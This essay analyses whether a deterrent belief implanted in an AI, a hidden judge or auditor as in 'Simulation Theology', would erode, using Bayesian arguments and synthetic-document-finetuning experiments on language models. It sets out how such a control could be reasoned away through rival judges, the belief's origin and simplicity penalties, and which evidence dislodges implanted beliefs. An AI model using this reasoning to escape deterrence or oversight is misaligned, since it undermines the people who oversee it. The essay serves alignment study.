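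An imaginary auditor has the same weakness, because it leaves none of the traces a real one would. A simple agent might never think to look for them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one such trace would turn up where the agent looks if J is true, and a 1% chance if there is no auditor. Finding nothing multiplies the odds on J by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4, which is the same effect as nearly 18 unpunished misdeeds. Ten independent checks of this kind that found nothing would lower the agent's credence in J from 99% to about 1%, even if it never heard of a misdeed.

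Yudkowsky thinks some lies go undetected. He points out that a penny on Earth pulls on the Moon, but too weakly for an astronomer to tell by looking at the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. His commenters thought he still exaggerated how easily lies are exposed. One replied that almost the same pebble could exist under a very different law of gravity, because other forces hold it together. Another imagined an AI lying about whether it had adopted a goal that would destroy humanity, and saw no way to catch the lie from connected facts until the AI acted on the goal. In a later essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky used a driveway pebble as an example, then added that a geologist had told him most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so a geologist couldn't tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble.

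These objections limit the argument without defeating it, since the connections among facts help an agent only where they are strong enough to detect.

### What the theorems guarantee

The worked example is an instance of a general result, the likelihood ratio convergence theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the probabilities of false hypotheses will very probably approach 0 as evidence accumulates, and the probability of a true hypothesis may then approach 1.

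David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this type in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* includes its statement and a proof. Two agents start with different probabilities, P and Q, for everything that could happen in an endless stream of data, and then both watch the stream. The theorem requires Q to be *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, which means that anything with a probability of zero under P also has a probability of zero under Q. Let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two agents give to any future event after n observations. If the requirement is met, dₙ goes to 0 with probability 1 under Q.

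This guarantee holds from Q's point of view. It holds from P's as well only if Q also does not rule out anything that P allows. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, summarise the condition as agreement on which events are possible.

The proof tracks the likelihood of the data so far under Q divided by its likelihood under P. Under P, the expected next value of this ratio always equals its current value, and the theorem's condition ensures that such a ratio converges to a limit. Roughly, once the ratio stops moving, new data no longer favour either agent, so the two must be making the same predictions. QuantEcon shows that the expected value of dₙ under Q is exactly half the expected distance, under P, between the ratio's current value and its limit.

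To apply the theorem to J, let Q be an accurate account of a world without a judge, and let P be the agent's overall expectations, which give 99% weight to J and 1% to Q. Because Q makes up 1% of P, anything possible under Q is also possible under P. The agent's forecasts must therefore approach those of an agent that never believed in J. If 5% of misdeeds are sanctioned and misdeeds continue indefinitely, the forecasts can converge only if the agent's credence in J goes to 0.

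The same holds for any starting credence below 1. At a credence of 1, the condition fails, because J assigns zero probability to an endless run of unpunished misdeeds. However many misdeeds go unpunished, the believer remains certain that a sanction will come eventually and the sceptic remains certain that it won't, so dₙ never falls below 1.

The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins can fail to apply to two agents even if they disagree only slightly. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, gives the example of two forecasters who agree about everything except two events, where each gives a probability of one in a million to an event that the other rules out. Vovk proves a version in which either the data discredit at least one of the forecasters or their forecasts converge. An agent certain of J would fall under the first possibility, since unpunished misdeeds would discredit its forecasts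 without changing its mind.

The 1962 theorem sets no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon simulates two agents watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially expects heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point, but the distance between their forecasts for the whole future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. An agent deciding what to do over the next few hours mostly needs the short-range forecasts. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) studies agreement on short-range forecasts, called weak merging, and identifies the data streams on which it occurs for all computable forecasters who start out close enough.

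These merging results all concern forecasts of what an agent will observe. They don't cover differences between beliefs that lead to the same forecasts, so they don't show that evidence would remove an unfalsifiable J.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The guarantee also requires the truth to be among the hypotheses the agent considers. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, examined a learner whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Under certain conditions, its credence ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that he called the asymptotic carrier. If one of the learner's hypotheses is true, the set contains only that one. Otherwise it may contain several, and the learner's credence may never settle into a fixed division among them.

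Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that credence gathers near the hypotheses closest to the truth. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average strength of the evidence each observation provides for the truth over a hypothesis.

Suppose the agent can imagine only three judges, who visibly punish 5%, 10% or 20% of misdeeds. If there is actually no judge, every misdeed goes unpunished, and the 5% judge fits this best. After a hundred unpunished misdeeds, the odds of the 5% judge relative to the 10% judge have risen by a factor of about 220. The agent becomes nearly certain that the mildest judge exists and never considers that there might be none.

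Evidence can even strengthen a false J. Suppose the agent does consider a world without a judge, but thinks that ordinary accidents affect only 2% of jobs when the real figure is 10%. If J adds a 5% chance of a sanction, the agent expects trouble after 6.9% of misdeeds with a judge and after 2% without one. Ten of its next hundred misdeeds then lead to trouble, all by accident. If its credence in J started at 1%, it would rise to 96%. The agent applies Bayes' theorem correctly, but because it underestimates the accident rate, it attributes accidents to a judge.

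Premise 3 of the erosion argument, that better prediction corrects false beliefs, therefore holds only if the agent can think of a better explanation than J, which more data will not supply. A more capable agent would be more likely to reconsider the accident rate it assumes and notice that a world without a judge then fits the evidence well. But it could improve in many other ways first.

### Making the belief true

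If J is true, the same arithmetic strengthens the belief. Suppose designers build an auditor that visibly sanctions 5% of misdeeds, and that something resembling a sanction happens by chance after only 0.1% of misdeeds. Each sanction multiplies the odds on J by 50, while each unpunished misdeed multiplies them by about 0.95. After a hundred misdeeds and five sanctions, an agent that started with a credence of 1% would put the odds on J at more than 26,000 to 1, so the designers would not have needed to install the belief.

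The review can happen later. Lukas Finnveden argues in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that, if nothing goes wrong first, people will eventually have extremely strong means of investigating the past, with millions of aligned superintelligences to help. He advises AI companies to save their models' weights and, ideally, the prompts and context, so that reviewers can reconstruct what each model did. But he wants companies to use the review to compensate AIs that helped people at a sacrifice to themselves, and he thinks people should avoid threatening AIs altogether. Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) discusses similar deals, in which humans pay AIs later if they can verify that the AIs complied.

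The value of a promised reward to an agent depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to receive it, just as the force of a threatened punishment does. If the agent gives probability p to receiving a reward worth R, the promise is worth pR to it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concludes that an AI needs more generous terms if it is unsure whether humans will keep their word.

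AIs would have good reason to be unsure whether what companies tell them is true. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) notes that companies routinely test models on invented scenarios and select everything the models learn from, and that no law forbids defrauding an AI. A company's statement that it will review an agent's acts is evidence only if the company would be less likely to make it if it were false. If companies announce imaginary auditors as readily as real ones, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so an announcement gives the agent almost no evidence that an auditor exists.

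To make such statements informative, Forethought proposes that a company reserve a pair of tags for statements it guarantees to be honest, block outsiders from using them, log every authorised use and publish a compliance report each quarter. The company would also keep the weights of every model it deployed, and would not remove its own violations from training data. There are exceptions, including one for models the company has trained to expect false statements inside the tags. Finnveden adds that people would discuss public commitments widely online, and that later models trained on this discussion might recognise it as too natural and extensive for a company to have faked.

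Other proposals rely less on trust in a distant future. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, and each completed deal would give an AI some evidence that the next promise will be kept. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a suggestion that AIs should have some of the private-law rights of corporations, such as the right to make contracts, which a court could then enforce.

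It isn't clear how much deception is compatible with a policy of honesty. Finnveden would still allow companies to mislead AIs about the safety measures that constrain them, which would seem to cover an imaginary auditor, because he thinks a policy can keep this separate from honest negotiation. He also suggests telling AIs that some of what they have learned about these measures is false, without saying which parts. He thinks the resulting uncertainty would preserve most of the benefit, and the compliance rule implies the same when L is large. But he expects the most capable misaligned AIs to work out anyway that companies use such tactics.

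Even a real and credible review has limits. Finnveden notes that compensation in the distant future has no value to an AI that cares only about the next year. A company also couldn't adequately compensate an AI for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the world. Reviewers may also see only part of what an agent does. If an auditor reads every change to a company's code but none of the agent's private messages, an agent that gets better at prediction will become more careful with the code and less careful with the messages.

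## What can wear down a belief that no observation can refute

In the earlier calculation, 180 unpunished misdeeds lowered an agent's credence in a judge from 99% to 1%. But if the judge does nothing until after the agent's last observation and then passes sentence, the credence stays at 99% however many misdeeds go unpunished.

### Why no observation counts

Let J be the belief in such a judge and O anything the agent might observe. J is unfalsifiable if, for every O,

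P(O given J) = P(O given not-J).

The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Ballivian (2015), in *Putting Falsifiability in its Probabilistic Place*, uses this ratio to define when a theory is insensitive to evidence, and adds that any theory open to genuine confirmation is also open to genuine disconfirmation. An agent's credence before an observation is the average of the credences it might have afterwards, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. So if one result would raise the credence, another must lower it. Designers therefore can't give a rational agent a J that experience could support but never undermine.

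So premise 3 of the erosion argument, that better prediction corrects false beliefs, fails for this J. But J is strictly unfalsifiable only if the agent would expect the same history with a judge as without one, and that condition is harder to meet than it looks. An agent might think that a judge who cared about people would probably have made a gentler world. Every famine the agent reads about would then count slightly against J, even though the judge never acts before the end.

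Some philosophers would deny that such a J has any content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describe a positivist view on which hypotheses with the same likelihoods are the same theory in different words. An agent that took this view would see no difference between J and its denial, so it would have nothing to fear. The notes defend only the weaker claim that different likelihoods imply different theories. An agent that cares what happens after its last observation has a practical reason to distinguish J from its denial, because only J includes a loss.

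When every likelihood ratio is 1, the agent's credence depends entirely on its prior. A better reasoner can still ask whether that prior was reasonable.

### The cost of each extra claim

The description-length prior, a formal version of Occam's razor, halves a hypothesis's probability for every bit added to its shortest description. A bit is a choice between two options, so three bits pick out one option from eight. If a doctrine makes ten independent claims that each take 3 bits to specify, the resulting 30 bits divide its prior probability by 2³⁰, or about a billion. The 3-bit figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured the length of such claims.

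Habdank lists the ten elements of Simulation Theology: an all-knowing and all-powerful optimizer, humanity as the purpose of the simulation, human free will and devotion, varied human lives, an AI that the optimizer can't extract, ignorance of exactly what the optimizer wants, interventions, parallel universes, open breaches of physical law, and shutdown. He thinks leaving out any of them would give the AI an opening for misconduct.

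The claims aren't independent, though. Breaches of physical law are one kind of intervention, and an all-powerful optimizer could end the run. An optimizer that trains on human lives would want varied ones, and the AI's ignorance of the optimizer's exact aims is to be expected. That leaves about six separate claims, or 18 bits, and a penalty of roughly 260,000, which doubles with each further bit. For an act worth 10, the expected loss L would then have to exceed 2.6 million, even if nothing else counted against the doctrine.

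Designers could try to offset the doctrine's falling probability by threatening a larger punishment. A very large number can have a short description. For example, "ten to the hundredth power" takes far fewer bits to describe than the roughly 332 that designers would have to add to the doctrine to make it less probable by that factor. A preference for simpler hypotheses therefore doesn't by itself remove the deterrent if the agent multiplies tiny probabilities by losses of any size.

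The penalty also depends on the language in which the agent writes its descriptions. Changing the language changes their lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. Enough data will outweigh that difference for a testable claim, but never for an unfalsifiable J, so an agent whose language had a short term for a cosmic judge could rate J highly forever. Habdank expects something like this to help, since he thinks models trained on human text will recognise the doctrine as an extension of patterns they already have. But a familiar doctrine can still need a long description, because an account of the world with a judge usually has to include everything in the account without one, plus the judge.

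Habdank himself makes one argument from economy. He objects that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality branches without end, would need unlimited computing power. In his doctrine, the optimizer runs a large but finite number of parallel universes and discontinues those that go badly. This saves computing power but does not reduce description length, because it adds a rule for discarding branches.

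The pressure on an agent to apply a description-length prior to J comes from consistency, not from any failed prediction. If the agent prefers simple hypotheses everywhere else because they predict well, it would need a reason to exempt J.

### Where the belief came from

If designers would install J whether or not a judge existed, an agent's conviction that J is true is no evidence for J, because the agent is just as likely to be convinced either way. Many other beliefs are reasonably treated as evidence of their own truth. Someone who remembers locking the door, for example, would probably not remember it if they hadn't. Since the agent's conviction gives it no such evidence, it should return to the credence in J it would otherwise have had. If that is one in 10,000 and the threshold is 0.01, J no longer deters it.

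This reasoning has a gap. Suppose the agent takes 99% as its prior and then learns that its designers would have installed J whether or not it was true. That discovery has a likelihood ratio of 1 as well, so the credence stays at 99%. To lower it, the agent has to treat the 99% as a product of its training, which may or may not be reliable, rather than as its starting point. Philosophers disagree about whether people should do the same with beliefs that come from their upbringing.

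*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning, and synthetic statements, which are true because of the facts. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

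Ronald Dworkin thought that learning a belief came from upbringing need not undermine it. If people have good reasons for the belief, they can "count it as a piece of luck" that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own mistakes. If she learned that someone had hypnotised her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt that belief, although the hypnosis has no bearing on where the capital is.

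She thinks an irrelevant influence undermines a belief only when it is evidence of error. Such influences are everywhere, so if all of them undermined beliefs, people would have to give up most of what they think. An AI needs this distinction even more than people do, because nearly everything it believes came from training that somebody else chose. It believes that Paris is in France because many people wrote so, and they wrote so largely because it is true. But the training that gave it J would have been the same if J were false, so it can drop J and still believe that Paris is in France.

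Another defence of inherited beliefs is permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion rational. Vavova answers that people can still violate their own standards, and that a belief's odd origin may be a sign that they have. An agent that asks for evidence before accepting other claims, but accepts J without any, would be violating its own standards.

Debunking arguments, which attack a belief through its causes, don't need to show that the belief is false. Van Eyghen, in *Debunking Arguments against Theistic Belief*, explains that they conclude only that belief in God is unjustified, and that this would hold even if God existed. The common objection that a bad origin does not show a belief to be false doesn't help designers much, because an agent's confidence in J can fall below the threshold for deterrence without the agent deciding that J is false. Dworkin's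 reply doesn't help much either. Cohen could fall back on arguments for the distinction, but an agent has no observations in favour of an unfalsifiable judge, so it would need some other kind of argument.

Habdank makes the origin of his doctrine easy to see. He explains beside each of the ten elements why alignment requires it. The optimizer can't extract the AI, for example, because otherwise the AI might try to take humanity's place. He also says that the doctrine's effectiveness does not depend on whether the universe is a simulation. An AI that read this would learn that its designers would have taught it the same doctrine even if the universe were not a simulation. Habdank does have an independent reason for part of the doctrine, since engineers already train robots in simulated worlds. This makes it a little more plausible that someone would run a simulation for training, but no more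 plausible that the trainees are human beings.

### Judges who want the opposite

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God even without good evidence, because the possible reward is infinite. Deterrence by J has the same structure, though the stake is usually finite. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* traces a famous objection to Diderot, who pointed out that other gods could offer the same prize. The corresponding rival to J is a judge K, who is equally impossible to observe and punishes the agent for *not* committing the forbidden act.

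Suppose the agent gives J credence p and K credence r, and either judge would cost it L. The act is worth G, as before. Committing the act has an expected value of G − pL and refraining has an expected value of −rL, so the agent complies only when

(p − r) × L > G.

If an act is worth 10 to the agent and the sanction is a loss of 1,000, a credence of 0.02 in J is enough on its own to deter the agent, because the expected loss is 20. If the agent also gives K a credence of 0.015, the net expected loss falls to 5 and the agent commits the act. If the two credences are equal, the expected losses cancel however large the sanction is, so no sanction can deter the agent.

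The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* attribute to Jordan an "ecumenical" reply to the many-gods objection. On this reply, even if many gods offer infinite rewards, it may still be rational to believe in one of them rather than none. The notes give two answers. A supreme pleasure machine, rather than a god, might provide the infinite reward whatever anyone believed. There might also be a "perverse master", a god suggested by Martin, who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* argues against an ambitious version of the objection and then revives it.

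An ecumenical reply works better for J than for Pascal. Designers don't need the agent to know which judge exists, as long as nearly all the judges it takes seriously would punish mass murder. Then p is its total credence in those judges, and r is its credence in the perverse ones. Bostrom's *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) gives a small reason to expect p to exceed r. He thinks simulators could conceivably reward their creatures according to familiar moral or religious norms, and that this is slightly more credible because the simulators might descend from humans who recognised those norms. Yudkowsky and Soares, as described earlier, saw no reason for an AI to favour a judge who protects people over an alien who wants them dead. Even if Bostrom is right, the difference between p and r could be very small.

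A larger sanction makes a small difference between p and r matter more, but it also makes the agent's conduct less stable. With a loss of a billion, the agent has reason to forgo a forbidden act worth 10 only if p exceeds r by more than one hundred-millionth. No agent could estimate the intentions of unobservable judges that accurately. If it came to think K slightly more likely than J, it would have reason to commit the forbidden act even if the act gained it nothing else. An infinite sanction is worse, because a positive credence in each judge gives both options an infinite expected loss, so the agent can't use expected loss to choose between them. Some philosophers avoid infinite expectations by giving God an infinitesimal probability, one smaller than any ordinary positive number, but an agent that treated J this way could ignore it.

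### Beliefs that improve no prediction

The pressures from simplicity, provenance and rival judges all require the agent to reflect. Training could also change J without any reflection. But if J makes no difference to any prediction the developers score, ordinary training on predictions doesn't favor removing it, because changing the weights that hold it would not reduce the error.

Further training can weaken the belief even if no observation refutes it. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that only weights that reduce the error keep their size. If each step multiplied the weights by 0.99999 (an invented but plausible figure), a weight with no other support would halve in about 69,000 steps. Training on new material can also overwrite what the network learned earlier, because the network uses the same weights for many things. A belief in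 judgment that the agent never uses might therefore survive a short period of further training but not a long one. This kind of loss stops once the weights are fixed.

Nearly all versions of J would affect what the agent does, however, because designers install the belief for that purpose. If they reward good conduct and J produces it, training will strengthen J, at least until the network finds a more direct way to produce the same conduct. If they reward finished tasks and forbidden shortcuts finish more of them, J lowers the agent's score by deterring those shortcuts. Training will then weaken either the belief or its effect on the agent's choices, even though nothing the agent observed counted against J.

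### Why guidance tends to bring in evidence

Designers could try to avoid most of these problems by keeping J very simple, but the simplest version, that someone will judge the agent, can't guide its conduct. It takes few bits to specify, but it gives the agent no idea what to avoid, and possible judges with opposite standards cancel each other out. J therefore has to specify what the judge punishes. "After your last observation, a judge will punish you for every person you killed" does this and still predicts nothing the agent could check, but it gives the agent no reason to believe in this judge rather than in one who punishes mercy. The designers can supply a reason by giving the judge a purpose and a history, but these usually have consequences that the agent can look for.

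In one version of his paper, Habdank proposes that the AI could detect the optimizer's help in "coincidences" that favour humanity. His example is based on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has found signs of other civilisations in a universe with so many planets. Perhaps nearly all life fails at some obstacle, or "Great Filter", before it can spread among the stars. Habdank thinks humanity's apparent success in passing many such filters could persuade an AI that the doctrine rests on evidence rather than speculation.

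If humanity's survival is evidence for the doctrine, a catastrophe must be evidence against it. Suppose an AI gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving a dangerous century with the optimizer's help and a 90% chance without it. Survival then multiplies the odds of the doctrine by 1.1, and a catastrophe divides them by 10. The AI would also have to consider that it could never have observed humanity's early extinction, since humans had to survive to build it. On one view of such selection effects, past survival is therefore no evidence for a protector, and the likelihood ratio for the coincidences is 1 again.

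Obvious violations of physical law would be much stronger evidence if anyone could confirm one. Bostrom is very sceptical of reported glitches in the simulation. He expects such reports whether or not people live in a simulation, because people hallucinate, misremember and commit fraud. Simulators advanced enough to create conscious people could also avoid noticeable anomalies or edit the memories of witnesses. A report of a glitch therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and so does the absence of reports.

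Perhaps the AI should refuse to run even a test that could settle whether it is in a simulation. Bostrom cites Preston Greene's argument that people who proved they were in a simulation could make it useless to its creators, who might then shut it down, and he agrees that it would probably be better not to try to find out. An AI that accepted this argument would have a reason to leave its belief unexamined, but only if it already took the possibility of a simulation seriously.

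### What the simulation argument leaves

An unfalsifiable J is most likely to survive if it is supported by an argument that a capable agent would accept without being trained to. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) gives such an argument for part of the doctrine. He argues that at least one of three claims is true: humanity will very likely go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage; posthuman civilisations almost never run many simulations of their own evolutionary history; or people today are almost certainly living in such a simulation. If the first two claims are false, people in simulations vastly outnumber people outside them. Both groups have the same kinds of experience, so someone who can't tell which group they are in should assume they are in the larger one.

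Bostrom thinks the evidence does not strongly favour any of the three claims, and he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" without naming a figure. Someone who divided their credence equally among the three would give it about a third. An AI could reach this credence without any special training, so learning that its designers had also installed a belief in simulators would not undermine that credence. The simplicity penalty is smaller too, because the simulators follow from premises about what technology will make possible.

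It is less clear that the argument covers an AI, because it is about simulations of human history, and Bostrom doubts that the same reasoning extends to observers whose experiences differ greatly from each other. But he also suggests that exceptionally influential people may have additional reason to suspect they are in a simulation, since simulators might find them more interesting. The first superintelligent AI could apply this reasoning to itself. Bostrom also thinks it plausible that thoughts about simulation will affect what a superintelligence chooses to do.

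Bostrom's simulation argument does not show that the simulators judge anyone. In his account, they could monitor everything that happens and intervene, but they would be natural beings, not strictly all-knowing or all-powerful. He treats rewards for good conduct as merely conceivable. His advice to people who might live in a simulation is roughly to do what they would do anyway, including being kind.

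Some invented figures show how much of the deterrent might remain. Suppose an AI has a credence of one third that it is in a simulation and thinks that one simulator in a hundred judges conduct. Of those judges, it expects 60% to punish harming humans and 40% to punish sparing them. The difference between its credences in the two kinds of judge is then 1/3 × 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.0007. To deter an act worth 10 to the AI, the threatened loss would have to exceed 15,000, so a loss of 100,000 would still deter it but a loss of 1,000 no longer would.

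The credence of one third could also rise. Bostrom points out that if civilisation came close to technological maturity with no clear danger in sight, early extinction would become less likely and the other two claims more likely. An AI that saw technology advancing safely would therefore have more reason to think it was in a simulation, but it still wouldn't know whether its simulators wanted it to protect people.

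## What experiments with implanted beliefs in language models show

The arguments so far concern what a good reasoner would do with a belief like J. Language models don't always reason that way, so we need experiments to learn whether they drop false beliefs. The closest evidence comes from researchers who implant ordinary falsehoods in a model, such as a wrong temperature for baking cakes, and then try to get the model to abandon them. These falsehoods don't involve a judge, and no experiment follows a single model as it becomes more capable, so the results are only indirect evidence about J.

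### How researchers implant a belief

The most successful method is *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), further training of a language model on generated documents that take a chosen claim for granted. Rowan Wang and colleagues described it in April 2025, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined it with Wang's help. Their version has four steps:

1. The researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It gives background, supporting reasons and consequences.
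2. A second language model proposes kinds of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then ideas for each kind, and then writes the documents and revises them. There are usually 40,000 per claim, with an average length of about 500 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.
3. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and add 40,000 ordinary web pages to the collection.
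4. They train the model to predict the text of this mixture, much as in its original training, but they adjust only a small set of added weights.

Without the marker and the web pages, the model brings up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. The model learns to associate talking about the claim with the marker, so it learns the content without learning to mention it everywhere. The documents for one claim cost about $80 to generate.

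Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to see what makes the method work. The documents worked better when they were consistent with the description of the imagined world and stated the claim directly. Realism mattered much less, and citing real institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Models trained on paraphrases of a single text answered direct questions about the claim as well as models trained on many kinds of document, but they used the claim much less in other contexts.

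A designer who wanted to install J this way would therefore need a coherent account of the judge and a wide range of documents that assume it. Simulation Theology already provides much of the account. The designer would also benefit because these models seem to learn what a document asserts largely regardless of who asserts it, whereas an ideal reasoner would discount a claim from an unreliable source.

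### What counts as believing

A model can repeat a claim without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues measured *belief depth*, or how closely an implanted claim resembles genuine knowledge in how the model uses it, how robust it is and how the model represents it internally. They implanted 24 false claims from four classes, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the model already knows |
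|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some reports that contradict it |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
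| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

For comparison, the researchers tried implanting the same claims with a prompt and with AlphaEdit, a technique that changes the weights linking a subject to a fact. The prompt was the best of 20 that a language model had written to be as convincing as possible. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly everything. Prompting worked well until someone challenged the model, which then often gave up the belief.

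The researchers also tested whether models would use an implanted claim in tasks where it mattered but wasn't mentioned. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The SDF models regularly used their implanted claims, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. One model had been trained to believe that financial traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked how to redesign a finance degree, it recommended courses in psychology and neuroscience, and supported this with the invented research from its training documents.

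Unlike the religious beliefs in the priming experiments, an implanted claim can evidently influence a language model's work without a reminder. J would have to do the same, because a forbidden shortcut doesn't come with a reminder about the judge.

J must also hold when acting on it means giving up something the agent wants. Slocum and colleagues came closest to testing this with scenarios in which an answer based on the false claim would cause real harm, so that the claim conflicted with the model's training to avoid harm. They compared the SDF models with an ordinary model instructed to pretend the claim was true. On subtle falsehoods and earlier events, the instructed model abandoned the claim much more often than the SDF models, which tended to keep it. This suggests that the SDF models were doing more than pretending.

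### Doubt, debate and longer reasoning

The robustness tests gave the strongest evidence against erosion. In one, the researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced how often the SDF models asserted their implanted claims.

One of these claims was that Kansas voters had removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, when they had voted to keep them. Despite the warning, the SDF model replied that "according to verified information" the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. A model that received the claim only in its prompt gave the correct result. The researchers then gave the SDF model a passage containing the false account, said that a model with some false beliefs had written the passage, and asked it to find the error. The SDF model raised a minor objection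 about whether a six-week abortion ban was still in force and repeated that the amendment had passed.

Debate was little better at dislodging the implanted claim. A second language model argued against the claim over four turns and pointed out contradictions. SDF models usually kept their position, and often tried to convert their opponent by citing details from the imagined world. When the researchers confronted them with outside facts that conflicted with the claim, the models often answered that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and accepted both the facts and the claim. A belief is *self-sealing* if its holder explains away contrary evidence, ignores it or counts it in the belief's favour. These models showed some of that tendency, although nobody had trained them to defend the claim.

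Slocum and colleagues then tested whether longer reasoning would weaken implanted beliefs. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and varied the length of that reasoning in four ways: asking for more steps, asking for deeper analysis, asking for as much thought as would fill a given time (up to a full working day), and enforcing an exact number of tokens. Every version told the model to think critically and look for contradictions. None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the implanted claims, even the egregious ones. The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims, but more often towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

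These results count against the expectation that reflection alone will expose a false belief in today's models. But the researchers let the reasoning run for only about 1,200 tokens, less than a thousand words, because Qwen3-32B began to repeat itself after that. They suspect that current training gives models no incentive to question what they firmly believe. Future training might provide one, or it might not, since most tasks don't require models to question firm beliefs.

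The kind of claim the model was thinking about also matters. Someone with a false memory of an election can't correct it by thinking harder, because nothing else they know settles who won. Two of the six claims in the reasoning test were about events of this kind. The two egregious claims are more informative, because a model that understood the subject well should have been able to find the conflict by itself.

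### Larger models and models that know about the method

Model size is the closest measure in these experiments of the rising capability in the erosion argument. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. Belief rates on open questions were already close to their maximum, but belief rose with size on two harder tests. In one of these, the model was given full descriptions of the true and false worlds and had to say which was real. The researchers also used synthetic conversations to train the GPT-4.1 models, the most capable family they tried, and the largest of these models believed the claims most strongly.

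At face value, this is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts. The likely explanation is that larger models learn more from the same amount of training, including falsehoods. But the experiment compares different models soon after the same training, while the erosion argument is about what happens to a belief later, as the agent makes more observations and draws more conclusions from them. A more capable model might learn a falsehood faster and still abandon it sooner. The results show that capable models can acquire a belief like J, but they don't show how long such a model would keep it.

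Slocum and colleagues also tested a weaker form of the provenance problem, in which models that know developers implant beliefs might discount what they learn from suspicious documents. They trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF and then used SDF on it. In a separate test, they put the post in the prompt of a model that already had an implanted belief. Neither the training nor the prompt reduced belief.

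The researchers even began every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened belief only in the egregious claims, although the models could easily recognise the documents as false when asked. Only one change prevented belief across all four classes. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that the claim was true, then removed the instruction. The model then answered truthfully, perhaps because it had learned to play a part without changing what it believed in its ordinary role.

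This bears on Habdank's plan to present his doctrine openly as a constructed hypothesis. A model might absorb the doctrine even if it is told where the doctrine came from. But if the training conversations seem to invite the model to act as though the doctrine were true, it might learn only to act that way, without believing it.

The models kept their implanted beliefs even after learning that the method existed, whereas a reasoner who considered where its beliefs came from might have given them up. But knowing about SDF in general doesn't tell a model which of its own beliefs were implanted, and a model that could identify them might respond differently. When the researchers asked SDF models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. The synthetic documents had used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and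 the models had learned to associate the claim with surprise. Better documents could remove that clue, but a more capable agent could look for others.

### Where implanted beliefs gave way

Other results in the same paper fit the erosion argument. Implanted beliefs in egregiously false claims were brittle. A model that had learned the inverse cube law of gravity would use it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Implanting worked better for false claims to which the original model assigned a higher probability. Across the 24 claims, this initial probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in results on most tests.

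J could fall anywhere on this scale. A company might build an automatic auditor for AI agents, so a model has little reason to find the idea implausible. Simulation Theology may seem very implausible to a model trained on a lot of physics and philosophy, but nobody has measured how implausible.

The other weakness is more serious for an agent at work. When the researchers simulated an agent's working environment and had a web search tool return a detailed account of the truth, the models' belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. The search result was the most effective contrary evidence they tried, ahead of the same account given by a user or in a prompt, and it worked much better than argument or instructions to doubt.

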